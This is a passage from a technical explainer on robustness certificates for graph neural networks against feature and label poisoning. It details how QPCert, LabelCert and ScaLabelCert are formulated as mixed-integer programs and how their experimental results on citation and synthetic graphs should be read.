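The SVM avoids all this because each weight lies between 0 and C and each kernel value lies in a known interval, so one can add up the largest and smallest possible values of yᵢf(xᵢ). The surplus uᵢ never needs to exceed the largest value minus 1, and the shortfall vᵢ never needs to exceed 1 minus the smallest. Setting Mᵤ and Mᵥ to these limits keeps them small without ruling out any attack. In the two-point example, 2α₁ − Q̃₁₂α₂ lies between −0.51 and 2, so Mᵤ = 1 and Mᵥ = 1.51 are safe for the first point.

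### Intervals in place of products

The second kind of product is αⱼQ̃ᵢⱼ, a weight times a kernel value, where both are unknown. QPCert replaces each one with a new variable Zᵢⱼ. If the kernel value is known to lie between aᵢⱼ and bᵢⱼ, the new variable only has to satisfy

αⱼ aᵢⱼ ≤ Zᵢⱼ ≤ αⱼ bᵢⱼ

The problem is now linear except for the switches, which makes it a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Very efficient commercial solvers exist for this type of problem. If the program's minimum is above zero, the prediction is certified. With m training labels, the program has (m + 1)² + 5m variables, of which 2m are switches. For example, 20 labels give 541 variables, including 40 switches.

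QPCert loses exactness in this last step. The step is exact for a single product, because any value of Zᵢⱼ within its limits corresponds to some kernel value within its interval. But the program allows these kernel values to vary independently, whereas real kernel values all come from one altered feature matrix. It even allows different values for Q̃₁₂ and Q̃₂₁, which are the same number.

In the two-point example this freedom is easy to see. The program's best attack uses 0.16 for the kernel value between the two training points in the first point's condition and 0.51 for the same kernel value in the second point's condition. The weights become 0.55 and 0.64, and the output is

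1.40 × 0.55 − 0.94 × 0.64 ≈ 0.17

The program's minimum of 0.17 is below the true minimum of 0.25 but still positive, so QPCert certifies the prediction. If the attacker may turn the point by up to 20 degrees, the true minimum is 0.12, so the prediction is still robust, but the program's minimum is −0.04 and QPCert fails to certify it. Both kernel intervals are as narrow as possible in this example, so all of the looseness comes from combining them.

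### How far a kernel value can move

In a realistic case the intervals themselves have to be computed. Features enter the NTKs in question only through XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between feature vectors, where X has one row per node. If the attacker adds γᵢ to the features of node i, the inner product of nodes i and j changes by

⟨γᵢ, xⱼ⟩ + ⟨xᵢ, γⱼ⟩ + ⟨γᵢ, γⱼ⟩

Suppose each feature may change by up to δ. The first term is then largest when every change has the same sign as the matching entry of xⱼ, which gives δ‖xⱼ‖₁, where ‖xⱼ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. The second term is at most δ‖xᵢ‖₁ in the same way, and the third is at most δ²d for d features. When both nodes are unverified, the shift is therefore at most

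δ‖xᵢ‖₁ + δ‖xⱼ‖₁ + δ²d

in either direction. If only one of the two is unverified, a single term remains. For a node's inner product with itself, the last term cannot be negative, so it drops out of the lower limit.

Gosch and colleagues turned the abstracts of scientific papers into vectors of 384 numbers with a standard sentence encoder. These vectors have length 1, according to the documentation of *retrievalkit minilm*, a port of the same encoder. If such a vector's length is spread over its entries roughly as in a random vector, a typical entry is about 0.05 and the absolute values add up to about 15.6. Take δ = 0.01, a fifth of a typical entry. The shift for two unverified papers is then at most

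0.156 + 0.156 + 0.038 ≈ 0.35

That is large for an inner product that lies between −1 and 1 on the clean data. It is so large because 384 small changes, each in the most harmful direction, add up. With p = 2 and the same δ, the corresponding limit is only about 0.02, so values of δ for different p are not comparable.

### Kernels for graph networks

The next step carries these limits through the formula for the kernel. For the networks with one hidden layer that Gosch and colleagues studied, the NTK has a common form:

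Q = M(Σ ⊙ Ė)Mᵀ + M E Mᵀ

Here ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, M describes how the network mixes information between nodes, and Σ (a matrix here, not a sum) holds the inner products that reach the hidden layer. With zᵢⱼ = Σᵢⱼ/√(ΣᵢᵢΣⱼⱼ), the cosine that belongs to nodes i and j, a ReLU layer has

Ėᵢⱼ = κ₀(zᵢⱼ) and Eᵢⱼ = √(ΣᵢᵢΣⱼⱼ) κ₁(zᵢⱼ)

where κ₀ and κ₁ are the functions introduced in the previous section. Without an activation function, every Ėᵢⱼ is 1 and E equals Σ.

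| Network | Mixing matrix M | Inner products Σ | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network (MLP) | identity | XXᵀ + 1 | ReLU |
| Graph convolutional network (GCN) | S | SXXᵀSᵀ | ReLU |
| Simplified graph convolution (SGC) | S | SXXᵀSᵀ | none |
| APPNP | P | XXᵀ + 1 | ReLU |

The plain network ignores the links, so its M is the identity matrix, and the formula reduces to the previous section's kernel except for the 1 that a bias adds to each inner product. The matrix S holds the graph's links, scaled in most of the experiments so that each node takes the average over itself and its neighbours. A GCN applies S once before the hidden layer and once after it, so S appears both inside and outside Σ. An altered node therefore affects the kernel values of nodes up to two links away. APPNP makes a prediction for each node from that node's features alone, then spreads the predictions over the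 graph. Its matrix P is based on PageRank, with a parameter between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight a node's own prediction keeps.

To use these kernels, Gosch and colleagues first had to extend the equivalence between networks and SVMs to graph networks. Chen and colleagues' argument depends on the kernel staying constant during training, and Gosch and colleagues showed that it still does so with mixing between nodes. They also derived the kernels for APPNP and two other architectures.

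Because the entries of M are never negative, lower and upper limits on the inner products give lower and upper limits on the kernel, respectively. The ReLU functions complicate the calculation because the cosine is a ratio of three bounded quantities. QPCert gets an upper limit on the cosine by dividing the largest possible inner product by the smallest possible lengths. Suppose two unverified abstracts have an inner product of 0.5. For the plain network, the cosine is 1.5/2 = 0.75. With δ = 0.01, the numerator can rise to 1.85 and the denominator can fall to 1.69, which gives 1.10. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the calculation has to cap it there. The limit is too high because the largest inner product and the smallest lengths usually require different changes to the vectors.

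### What the tightness theorem covers

Gosch and colleagues prove a theorem headed "NTK bounds are tight", but its scope is narrower than the heading may suggest. It concerns networks with linear activations, and they note that the bounds cannot be tight when there are non-linearities. Of the networks in the table, it therefore covers only SGC. The theorem also includes APPNP, but only a version without the ReLU used in the experiments.

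For the linear networks, the proof gives feature vectors for which an attacker can reach a given limit exactly. For instance, when all features are positive, adding δ to every feature of the altered nodes raises the inner products to their upper limits. To reach the lower limit for the inner product of two altered nodes, the proof uses one node with positive features and one with negative features. So on some data sets, an attacker can make a particular kernel value as high or as low as QPCert assumes. This doesn't establish that an attacker can do so on every data set, or that one attack can bring some kernel values to their upper limits and others to their lower limits at the same time.

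An attacker usually needs to do this, because changing a prediction is easier if the altered node becomes more similar to some training examples and less similar to others. Suppose two verified training abstracts have an inner product of 0.5, and a third is unverified. The difference between the two verified vectors has length 1, and the absolute values of its entries again add up to about 15.6. With δ = 0.01, the attacker can therefore change the difference between the third abstract's inner products with these two by at most 0.156. Taken separately, the limits allow one inner product to rise by 0.156 and the other to fall by 0.156, which changes the difference by 0.31. QPCert's limits therefore allow twice the real effect, even though each is attainable on its own.

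### Experiments

The experiments cover four attack settings, which differ in which nodes the attacker can alter. In a poisoning attack, the test nodes are unlabelled nodes in the training graph. In a backdoor attack, the researchers remove the test node before training and add it back afterwards with altered features.

| Setting | Nodes altered during training | Is the test node altered? |
|---|---|---|
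| Poison labelled | labelled nodes | no |
| Poison unlabelled | unlabelled nodes | only if it is among the altered nodes |
| Backdoor labelled | labelled nodes | yes |
| Backdoor unlabelled | unlabelled nodes | yes |

Poisoning the unlabelled nodes is a realistic threat when a small labelled set has been checked by hand and the rest has not. In each setting the researchers treated between 1% and 100% of the reachable nodes, drawn at random, as unverified. A result for 10% is therefore an average over random choices, and an attacker who could pick the most useful 10% might do more damage. Only the results for 100% cover every choice of nodes.

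The data came from three sources. The first is Cora-ML, a citation network of 2,995 machine learning papers in seven classes, with 20 labels per class. Most tests used only its two largest classes, which contain 1,235 papers, with 10 labels per class. The researchers also used the two largest classes of WikiCS, a network of linked Wikipedia articles about computer science, which contain 4,660 articles. The third source is a random model that generates graphs of 200 nodes in two classes, with 40 labels per class. It links two nodes with a probability of 3.17% if they belong to the same class and 0.74% otherwise, so a node has about four neighbours. A classifier needs both the features and the links to do well on these graphs. All the networks tested are infinitely wide, so in practice the researchers trained SVMs with the corresponding kernels, usually those of networks with one hidden layer,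 and solved the MILPs with a commercial solver.

When all the labelled nodes of the two-class Cora-ML graph are unverified, QPCert still certifies a useful share of predictions. Every graph network has a clearly higher certified accuracy than the plain network, and the same holds on the synthetic graphs. A likely reason is that graph networks average each node's features with those of its neighbours. If a node has four neighbours and one of these five nodes is altered, the average moves by only a fifth as much as the altered node. But when all five are altered, the average can move by the full δ, so this dilution cannot be the whole explanation here. Using the neighbours' features also gives the classifier more evidence about each node.

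Since QPCert is incomplete, a higher certified accuracy could also mean that one kernel is easier to bound than another. The comparison is most convincing when the attacker poisons only unlabelled nodes. The plain network never uses those nodes' features in training, so the attack can harm it only at test nodes that are altered, and its certified accuracy drops only slightly. A graph network that does better in this setting does so even though its own certificate is loose. On the synthetic graphs, with 20% of the unlabelled nodes unverified, all the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than the plain network until δ reached about 0.2. The results were similar on the two-class Cora-ML graph with 10% unverified.

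On the synthetic graphs, δ is a fraction of the distance between the two class averages in each feature. That distance is about 0.57, and the random noise in each feature has a standard deviation of 1, so a δ of 0.2 allows each feature to change by about 0.11 standard deviations. The guarantees cover small, coordinated changes that would be hard to notice in any one node.

Graph networks also did much better than the plain network under backdoor attacks on unlabelled nodes. In this setting the plain network trains on clean data, but it classifies the test node from that node's altered features alone, whereas a graph network also uses the node's neighbours.

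The advantage of graph networks is weaker on the other data. On WikiCS, with only 2% of the unlabelled nodes unverified, they beat the plain network up to a certain δ and fell behind it beyond that. Gosch and colleagues remark that altering a few nodes can cause a steep loss. With all seven classes of Cora-ML and 5% of the unlabelled nodes unverified, only SGC did better than the plain network. The certificate is also weaker with several classes. It trains one SVM per class, computes the lowest output the attacker can give the predicted class and the highest output for each of the others, and certifies the prediction if the lowest output for the predicted class is still above all the others. Each of these worst cases may come from a different attack, although the attacker can carry out only one.

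### More links help, then hurt

The synthetic graphs allowed the number of links to vary while everything else stayed the same. For a GCN with poisoned unlabelled nodes, more links raised certified accuracy when δ was below about 0.05. Above that, graphs with more links had much lower certified accuracy than those with fewer. The other architectures and attack settings showed the same trend.

Gosch and colleagues report the reversal but do not fully explain it. One explanation that fits is that a node with more neighbours averages over more evidence, which makes its clean prediction more secure, but the attacker is also likely to control more of those neighbours. The added security is enough to withstand small changes, but large changes can overcome it because they reach the node through more neighbours at once. The results on WikiCS also fit this explanation, since that graph has about 16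 links per node and the two-class Cora-ML graph has about two. The comparison is only suggestive, because the data sets differ in many other ways.

APPNP has a similar turning point. On the two-class Cora-ML graph with poisoned unlabelled nodes, giving a node's own prediction more weight lowered certified accuracy when δ was below 0.1 and raised it when δ was above 0.1. Changing this weight alters how much existing links count, without adding or removing any. The reversal did not occur in the other attack settings.

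On the synthetic graphs, changing the regularisation parameter C had little effect on ordinary accuracy but could strongly affect certified accuracy. Choosing C by ordinary accuracy alone may therefore produce a much less certifiable model than necessary.

### The gap to real attacks

To find out how much QPCert underestimates robustness, Gosch and colleagues attacked the models. Their attack starts from the clean features and adjusts the poisoned ones step by step, following the gradient of the final prediction through the SVM's training. Each successful attack proves that a prediction is not robust, so the attacks give an upper limit on the share of robust predictions, while QPCert gives a lower limit.

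At small δ, the limits from QPCert and the attack nearly coincide, so QPCert's answer is close to exact. The gap widens as δ grows, leaving more predictions that QPCert cannot certify and the attack cannot reverse. It is unknown whether any poisoning within the allowed δ could reverse them. Gosch and colleagues think the gap probably comes from the kernel bounds, because QPCert bounds each kernel value separately. A stronger attack might also narrow the gap by reversing some of these predictions.

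The gap makes the comparisons at larger δ harder to interpret. SGC often came out best, but Gosch and colleagues suspect that some of its lead may come from its linear activations, which make its kernel easier to bound. The same doubt applies to the densely linked graphs, where each kernel value combines the features of more nodes. The bound therefore adds up more separate worst cases, and some of the drop in certified accuracy beyond δ = 0.05 may come from the certificate rather than the network.

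## LabelCert: exact answers for flipped labels

QPCert leaves some predictions undecided because it bounds each kernel value separately. An attacker who only flips labels does not change the kernel, and for this case Sabanayagam and colleagues developed LabelCert, which decides every test prediction. It either proves the prediction robust or produces a set of flips that reverses it. Differences in results between networks are therefore due to the networks themselves and not to the tightness of the proof.

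LabelCert's answers are exact for an SVM with a given kernel, and therefore for an infinitely wide network whose NTK is that kernel. Sabanayagam and colleagues describe LabelCert as the first exact poisoning certificate for neural networks. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) also present their method as a first in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, but it covers small finite networks and encodes their gradient steps directly.

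### Turning products into linear constraints

Let ỹᵢ be the label of training example i after the attack and αᵢ its weight after retraining. The attacker wants to make

ŷ Σᵢ ỹᵢ αᵢ Qₜᵢ

as small as possible. As in QPCert, the KKT conditions take the place of training. The main condition for each training example is now

Σⱼ ỹᵢ ỹⱼ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ = 1 + uᵢ − vᵢ

and the same kind of switches and big-M constants handle the rest. The kernel values are known numbers here, while the labels and the weights are unknown. The attacker's objective therefore contains products of a label and a weight, and the condition contains products of two labels and a weight.

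Unlike QPCert's kernel values, which can lie anywhere in an interval, a label has only two possible values, and multiplying by it either keeps a number or reverses its sign. LabelCert introduces a new variable zᵢ for the product ỹᵢαᵢ and requires

−αᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ αᵢ

αᵢ − C(1 − ỹᵢ) ≤ zᵢ ≤ C(1 + ỹᵢ) − αᵢ

If ỹᵢ = 1, the left half of the second line becomes αᵢ ≤ zᵢ. Together with zᵢ ≤ αᵢ from the first line, this forces zᵢ = αᵢ. The right half becomes zᵢ ≤ 2C − αᵢ, which always holds because no weight exceeds C. If ỹᵢ = −1, the right half becomes zᵢ ≤ −αᵢ, and the first line then forces zᵢ = −αᵢ. This works because the cap on the weights determines how much slack a constraint needs when it should have no effect.

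The same idea works for the remaining product. A variable Rᵢⱼ stands for ỹᵢzⱼ, with the constraints

−C(1 + ỹᵢ) ≤ Rᵢⱼ + zⱼ ≤ C(1 + ỹᵢ)

−C(1 − ỹᵢ) ≤ Rᵢⱼ − zⱼ ≤ C(1 − ỹᵢ)

The second line forces Rᵢⱼ = zⱼ when ỹᵢ = 1, and the first line forces Rᵢⱼ = −zⱼ when ỹᵢ = −1. The condition for each training example then becomes the linear equation Σⱼ Rᵢⱼ Qᵢⱼ = 1 + uᵢ − vᵢ.

The budget takes one more line. Writing ỹᵢ = 2y′ᵢ − 1, where y′ᵢ is either 0 or 1, ensures that every label is +1 or −1. The limit on the number of flips is then

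Σᵢ (1 − yᵢ ỹᵢ) ≤ 2⌊εm⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. An unchanged label adds 0 to the sum and a flipped label adds 2.

The result is a MILP that minimises ŷ Σᵢ zᵢ Qₜᵢ. If the minimum is above zero, the prediction is robust. If it is zero or below, the prediction is not robust, since an output of exactly zero counts as a success for the attacker, and the solution shows which labels to flip. The test is exact only because each label ỹᵢ must be −1 or 1. If ỹᵢ could be 0, zᵢ could take a range of values for a given weight, and the program would include classifiers that no training set produces.

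The two-point example with C = 1 shows the difference from QPCert. On clean data, z = (0.59, −0.59) and the output is 0.39. With one flip allowed, the attacker has two options:

- Flipping the first label gives z = (−0.43, −0.43) and an output of −1.10. Here R₁₂ = 0.43, and the first point's condition holds because 2 × 0.43 + 0.32 × 0.43 ≈ 1.
- Flipping the second label gives z = (0.43, 0.43) and an output of 1.10.

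The program's minimum is −1.10, so the prediction is not robust. Unlike in QPCert's program, each solution corresponds to an actual attack, here a relabelling, and to the SVM trained on the relabelled data.

Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) had earlier used a similar approach to design label-flipping attacks in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*. They used the NTK of an infinitely wide GCN but replaced the training loss with the squared loss, so the weights in the output do not depend on the labels. They proved that one can drop the whole-number condition without changing the optimum, which makes the program easy to solve. Changing the loss is acceptable for an attack because the attacker can test the resulting flips on the real network. LabelCert keeps the hinge loss, so its weights depend on the labels and its program is much harder to solve.

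### More than two classes

For K classes, LabelCert uses K SVMs, each separating one class from all the others. The prediction is the class whose SVM gives the highest output. When an attacker changes a training point's label from class a to class b, its label changes from +1 to −1 in the SVM for a, changes from −1 to +1 in the SVM for b, and stays −1 in the others.

The exact certificate puts all K SVMs into a single program. Each labelled node gets K binary variables, exactly one of which must be 1, so that all the SVMs train on the same poisoned labels. The program minimises the gap between the output for the predicted class and the highest output among the other classes. Further binary variables select the class with that highest output.

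A certificate that needs less computation bounds the output of each SVM separately, as QPCert does. This version is incomplete because each bound may assume a different set of flips.

The incomplete certificate takes less computation than the exact one, and in practice it certified almost as much. Sabanayagam and colleagues compared the two on the six-class Citeseer data, with 120 labels, for four networks and budgets of one, two, three and six flips. Certified accuracy was the same in 14 of the 16 cases and differed by 0.6 percentage points in the other two. Half of the 16 cases are uninformative, because the exact figure was zero and a sound incomplete certificate must then give zero as well. But the results were also close in the other half. For SGC with one flip, the exact certificate gave 35.3% and the incomplete one 34.7%.

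Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest this is because the best attack probably moves labels from the predicted class to its closest rival. Each such flip lowers the predicted class's output and raises the rival's, so the attacks that the faster version treats separately are nearly the same attack. There is no such comparison for the seven-class Cora-ML data because the exact program took too long to solve.

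### Certifying one prediction at a time

Most of the experiments use two classes with ten labels each, so a budget of 5% allows one flipped label. On the two-class Cora-ML graph, certified accuracy at this budget was 79.1% for APPNP and 52.8% for GraphSAGE, a graph network that processes a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours. For a plain network it was 22.7%, so on more than three quarters of the test nodes, that network is either already wrong or one flip can change its answer.

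These figures are averages over five random seeds, with standard deviations of 10.9, 5.8 and 5 points respectively. The gap between APPNP and the plain network is far too large to come from variation between seeds, but such variation could explain many of the smaller gaps between graph networks.

At 20%, or four flips, the certificate could not prove any prediction robust on this graph, whatever the network. Because it is exact, this means that four flips are enough to overturn any single prediction. On the two-class Citeseer graph, 15% was enough. On the synthetic graphs, most networks had no robust predictions left at 20%, while SGC still had some at 25%. The most robust network also varied. It was APPNP on Cora-ML, a GCN with skip-connections on Citeseer and SGC on the synthetic graphs. (A skip-connection passes the output of an early layer directly to a later one.)

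On the six-class Citeseer data, a budget of 1% allows one flip among 120 labels. Allowing that flip reduced the certified accuracy of a GCN from 66% to 10.7%, and allowing two reduced it to zero. SGC fell from 65.3% to 35.3% with one flip, and two GCNs with skip-connections fell to about 20%. These are averages over only three seeds, but the drop for the GCN is many times larger than the standard deviations of about 3 points.

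The certificate considers each test node with the flip that is worst for that node. Different nodes have different worst flips, so the result doesn't mean that an attacker can reduce the GCN's accuracy to 10.7% by flipping one label. Lingam and colleagues looked for the single flip that most reduces accuracy on a whole test set. They tried every possible flip on a very small version of Cora-ML, and the worst one cut a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%.

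### Checking the answers by enumeration

For the two-class experiments, trying every possible set of flips is more feasible than Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest. They write that this is the only baseline for an exact certificate, and that it is infeasible beyond one or two flips. With 20 labels, there are 20 ways to flip one, 190 to flip two, 1,140 to flip three and 4,845 to flip four. An attacker who can flip up to 20% of the labels therefore has only 6,195 relabellings to choose from.

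Each relabelling would require retraining an SVM with 20 weights, a convex problem that a computer typically solves in milliseconds. The kernel stays the same, and each retrained SVM classifies the entire test set at once. Even all 1,048,576 ways of assigning two labels to 20 nodes would be manageable. The figure of 10.7% for six-class Citeseer would also be easy to check, since flipping one of 120 labels allows only 600 relabellings. The remark would be fair for an ordinary GNN that had to be retrained from scratch for each relabelling, but LabelCert certifies the SVM.

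This takes nothing away from the results, and makes them easier to verify. It does mean that the MILP was not essential for most of them. Its value lies in larger problems, because the number of relabellings grows very quickly:

| Training labels | Classes | Budget | Largest number of flips | Relabellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 5% | 1 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 20% | 4 | 6,195 |
| 40 | 2 | 20% | 8 | about 100 million |
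| 120 | 6 | 1% | 1 | 600 |
| 120 | 6 | 5% | 6 | about 58 trillion |

Sabanayagam and colleagues repeated some of their synthetic experiments with 40 labels and found much the same behaviour, including the same ranking of networks when predictions are certified one at a time. Mohgaonkar and colleagues consider LabelCert practical only for data sets with up to a few hundred training points. So the MILP is useful in a fairly narrow range of data set sizes, where enumeration is too slow but the MILP is not.

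### One attack for the whole test set

An attacker must use the same poisoned data set against every test input, so LabelCert also has a collective certificate. It gives the largest number of test predictions that a single set of label flips can reverse.

For each test node t, the program has a variable cₜ that equals 1 if the attack reverses the prediction and 0 if it does not. The output pₜ = Σᵢ zᵢ Qₜᵢ always lies between −hₜ and hₜ, where hₜ = C Σᵢ |Qₜᵢ|, because no weight exceeds C. If the output on clean data is positive, the constraints are

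pₜ ≤ hₜ(1 − cₜ) and pₜ ≥ −hₜ cₜ

For a test node with a positive clean output, cₜ = 1 requires an output of zero or less, and cₜ = 0 requires an output of zero or more. These inequalities are reversed for nodes with negative clean outputs. Every test node's output depends on the same variables zᵢ, so the attacker has to use the same flips against all of them. The program maximises Σₜ cₜ, and the certified ratio is the fraction of predictions that remain unchanged.

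On two-class Cora-ML at a budget of 20%, the sample-wise certificate shows that no prediction is robust, but the collective certificate certifies 43.6% of predictions for a GCN, 46.0% for SGC and 42.8% for APPNP. The results differ because the sample-wise certificate lets the attacker choose a new set of four flips for each node. For each GCN prediction, some set of four flips reverses it, but on average no single set reverses more than 56.4% of the predictions.

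The two certificates are therefore useful to different people. The operator of a classifier may care mainly about how many predictions an attack could change, which the collective certificate bounds. But that certificate gives no assurance to someone whose loan application depends on one prediction, because the 43.6% of predictions that stay unchanged may be for different nodes under different attacks.

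The collective figures are certified ratios, so a changed prediction lowers them even if the attack corrects a mistake. For the real graphs, the researchers used random samples of 50 unlabelled nodes, so each prediction is 2% of a sample.

The ranking of networks can also change. On two-class Cora-ML with two flips, APPNP had the highest certified accuracy when the attacker could choose different flips for each prediction, but SGC had the highest certified ratio when the same flips had to be used against all predictions.

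### A plateau at intermediate budgets

On some graphs, the certified ratio unexpectedly levels off as the attacker gets more flips, then drops again at much larger budgets. The table shows the collective certified ratio of a GCN, in percent. Polblogs is a network of links between political blogs, and its nodes have no features.

| Data | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
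| Cora-ML, two classes | 86.4 | 55.6 | 46.8 | 43.6 | 43.6 | 41.6 | 8.4 |
| Polblogs | 73.2 | 42.4 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 4.4 |
| Synthetic graphs | 85.7 | 67.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 | 40.8 | 34.7 | 2.9 |
| Citeseer, two classes | 65.6 | 50.0 | 41.6 | 35.6 | 29.2 | 21.6 | 6.8 |

The small number of seeds is less of a concern for Cora-ML and Polblogs. With the same training labels and test nodes, a larger budget cannot raise the certified ratio. So if the average on Cora-ML is 43.6% at budgets of both 20% and 25%, the extra flip didn't help the attacker in any of the five runs. On Polblogs, doubling the number of flips from three to six didn't help either. With an ordinary attack algorithm, a flat stretch like this could mean that the algorithm failed to find a better attack, but an exact certificate rules that out.

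The plateau is less general than Sabanayagam and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they report it for all data sets and architectures. They acknowledge that their detailed results are more mixed. On the synthetic graphs, SGC falls steadily from 82.3% at a budget of 15% to 27.6% at 30%. On two-class Citeseer, they point to networks that lose somewhat less between budgets of 10% and 30% than between 30% and 50%. But the GCN in the table loses more over the first range (28.4 points) than over the second (14.8 points).

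Sabanayagam and colleagues do not know what causes the plateau. It is strongest on Polblogs, which suggests that it may be stronger when the links carry more information than the features. Adding links to the synthetic graphs can also produce a plateau. But the links cannot be the whole explanation, because a plain network, which ignores them, also stays almost level on the synthetic graphs, at 43.8% for a budget of 15% and 43.4% for a budget of 20%.

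A simple mechanism may explain many of these figures, although this is a conjecture. Suppose the attacker flips labels mainly in one class. With enough flips, the classifier assigns every test node to the other class. Nodes that it already assigned there keep their predictions, and further flips of the same kind have no effect. If the attacker chooses the more harmful direction, slightly less than half of the predictions survive, which is where the clearest plateaus lie. The mechanism would also explain why no single prediction on Cora-ML is robust at a budget of 20% while over 40% survive any one attack, since the attacker can push all nodes into either class but not into both at once.

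To reverse the surviving predictions as well, the attacker would have to flip labels in both classes, which takes a larger budget. If the attacker flips every label, the products yᵢyⱼ in the training problem stay the same, so the weights do too, and every output changes sign. The certified ratio must then be zero, as Sabanayagam and colleagues found for all networks. The conjecture also fits the drop in the standard deviation for the GCN on Cora-ML, from 10.7 points at 10% to 2.3 at 20%, since the height of the plateau would depend mostly on how the clean predictions divide between the classes. Checking whether the surviving predictions all belong to one class would test the conjecture.

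### Activations, depth and links

It was unclear how much of SGC's lead under QPCert came from its kernel being easier to bound. LabelCert's answers for flipped labels are exact, so that explanation doesn't apply, and SGC is still well ahead on some datasets. On the synthetic graphs with three flips, its collective certified ratio was 82.3%, compared with 48.0% for a GCN. On Polblogs with two flips, the ratios were 89.6% and 42.4%.

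On other data the advantage is small or absent. On two-class Cora-ML with two flips, SGC led by 7.6 points, but the uncertainty in that difference is roughly 6 points, given five seeds and standard deviations of about 10 points. On two-class Citeseer the difference was 0.4 points, and on WikiCS with three flips SGC was 6 points behind. From rankings averaged over many budgets, Sabanayagam and colleagues conclude that linear activations are as good as or better than ReLU for robustness. The individual results are better evidence of a large benefit on some graphs than of a general rule. They also cover only flipped labels, so they do not show how much of SGC's lead against altered features was real.

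Going from one hidden layer to two or four mostly reduced robustness or made little difference. Skip-connections, which often help deep networks stay accurate, did not make the extra layers beneficial. An exception was two-class Cora-ML, where a GCN with four hidden layers did better than one with a single layer at small budgets, although one with two layers did worse.

As with altered features, denser synthetic graphs were more robust against weaker attacks but less robust against strong ones. Loose bounds might explain part of that reversal in QPCert's results, but LabelCert is exact, so here the reversal must be a property of the networks. Adding links only within each class had a similar effect.

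Giving the links more weight in the network also helped at small and intermediate budgets and hurt at large ones. Comparison with a plain network, which uses no links, shows the same pattern. On two-class Cora-ML, the plain network had the lowest certified ratio of any network at a 5% budget (66.0%) and the highest at a 50% budget (17.2%).

Differences in regularisation can confound such comparisons even when the certificates are exact. Each network had its own regularisation constant C, chosen by cross-validation (testing each candidate value on labels held back from training). On two-class Citeseer with a budget of 5%, the GCN with skip-connections beat the plain GCN by 81.2% to 65.6%. Its C was 0.075, while the plain GCN's was 0.75. Some of that lead may come from stronger regularisation rather than the skip-connections, although the two values of C are comparable only if the kernels have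 the same scale. Comparing both networks over a range of C values would separate the two effects.

### Which labels, and which classifier

The small training sets were also balanced, with the same number of labels from each class. Lingam and colleagues list this among six common flaws in research on label poisoning for GNNs. In practice, labelled nodes are more likely to reflect the real proportions of the classes. When Lingam and colleagues drew training sets in those proportions, attacks on Cora-ML did less damage, by up to 17 percentage points for the more sophisticated attacks. LabelCert's figures could therefore well be more pessimistic than those for a typical training set, although the effect may differ because its tasks have two classes and the Cora-ML experiments used seven.

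Another of the flaws concerns tuning. A defender who receives poisoned labels will normally use them to choose settings such as C as well as to train the model. Lingam and colleagues found that retuning after an attack recovers some accuracy if the defender has clean labels to tune on, but that attacks become more effective when those labels are poisoned too. LabelCert keeps C fixed while the attacker varies the labels, so its guarantee does not cover flips that change a prediction by leading the defender to choose a different C.

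An exact certificate also measures a classifier's robustness without improving it. LabelCert does not change training, and voting methods with proven guarantees against flipped labels existed before it, although MCML's *From Vulnerable to Verified* (2025), a summary from the Munich research centre to which several of the researchers belong, calls it "the first provable defence against label poisoning in deep learning". Empirical defences do change training. For example, the method in Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach's *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning* (2026) finds nodes whose labels fit poorly with their neighbours' labels and deliberately flips them during training. It has no guarantee, and LabelCert cannot provide one because the equivalence with an SVM does not cover that kind of training.

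A comparison with a voting method shows how much the choice of classifier matters. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) divide the labels among many GNNs, each of which generates extra labels for its own training, and take a majority vote. Their proof assumes that one flipped label is enough to change a GNN's vote, which is often too pessimistic. On two-class Cora-ML with 5% of the labels flipped, the vote had a certified accuracy of 66.5% and LabelCert 68.7%, but the vote's standard deviation of 17.8 points makes this comparison inconclusive. With 10% flipped, the vote had a slightly higher certified accuracy than LabelCert (36.2% compared with 32.6%, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.0 points), even though LabelCert's proof for a single network is exact.

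## ScaLabelCert: a fast exact certificate under strong regularisation

LabelCert needs a large program because flipping a label can change every weight in the SVM. Mohgaonkar and colleagues avoid this by choosing the regularisation constant C so small that every weight equals C, whatever the labels are. The attacker then only has to choose which signs to reverse in a sum of known terms, and the best strategy is to start with the largest. Like LabelCert, the resulting method, ScaLabelCert, is exact for infinitely wide networks, and it can handle the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. But for networks trained with the hinge loss, it applies only under very strong regularisation, so its usefulness depends on how good such classifiers are.

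### Why the weights stop changing

The condition on C depends only on the kernel. Add up the absolute values in each row of the kernel matrix Q and take the largest of these m sums. If

C · maxᵢ Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ| ≤ 1

then αᵢ = C for every training example and every choice of labels.

To prove this, Mohgaonkar and colleagues look at the derivative of the SVM's dual objective with respect to the weight αᵢ, which is

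Σⱼ yᵢ yⱼ αⱼ Qᵢⱼ − 1

Each label is +1 or −1 and each weight lies between 0 and C, so the sum is at most C Σⱼ |Qᵢⱼ|, which the condition keeps at or below 1. The derivative is therefore never positive, whatever the labels and the other weights are. Training minimises the objective, and raising a weight never increases it, so setting every weight to its cap gives an optimum. If the largest row sum equals exactly 1/C, other weights may be optimal too, but they give the same predictions. The predicted class of a test input t is now the sign of

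Σᵢ yᵢ Qₜᵢ

The constant C has dropped out because it only scales the output.

The sum in the derivative is yᵢf(xᵢ), so the condition keeps every training example from passing the margin. If the condition fails for some row, an attacker who could choose all the labels could make every term in that row positive, and the weights could not all equal C. The condition is therefore as loose as possible for such an attacker. If the attacker can flip only a few labels, the weights could still all equal C at a somewhat larger C.

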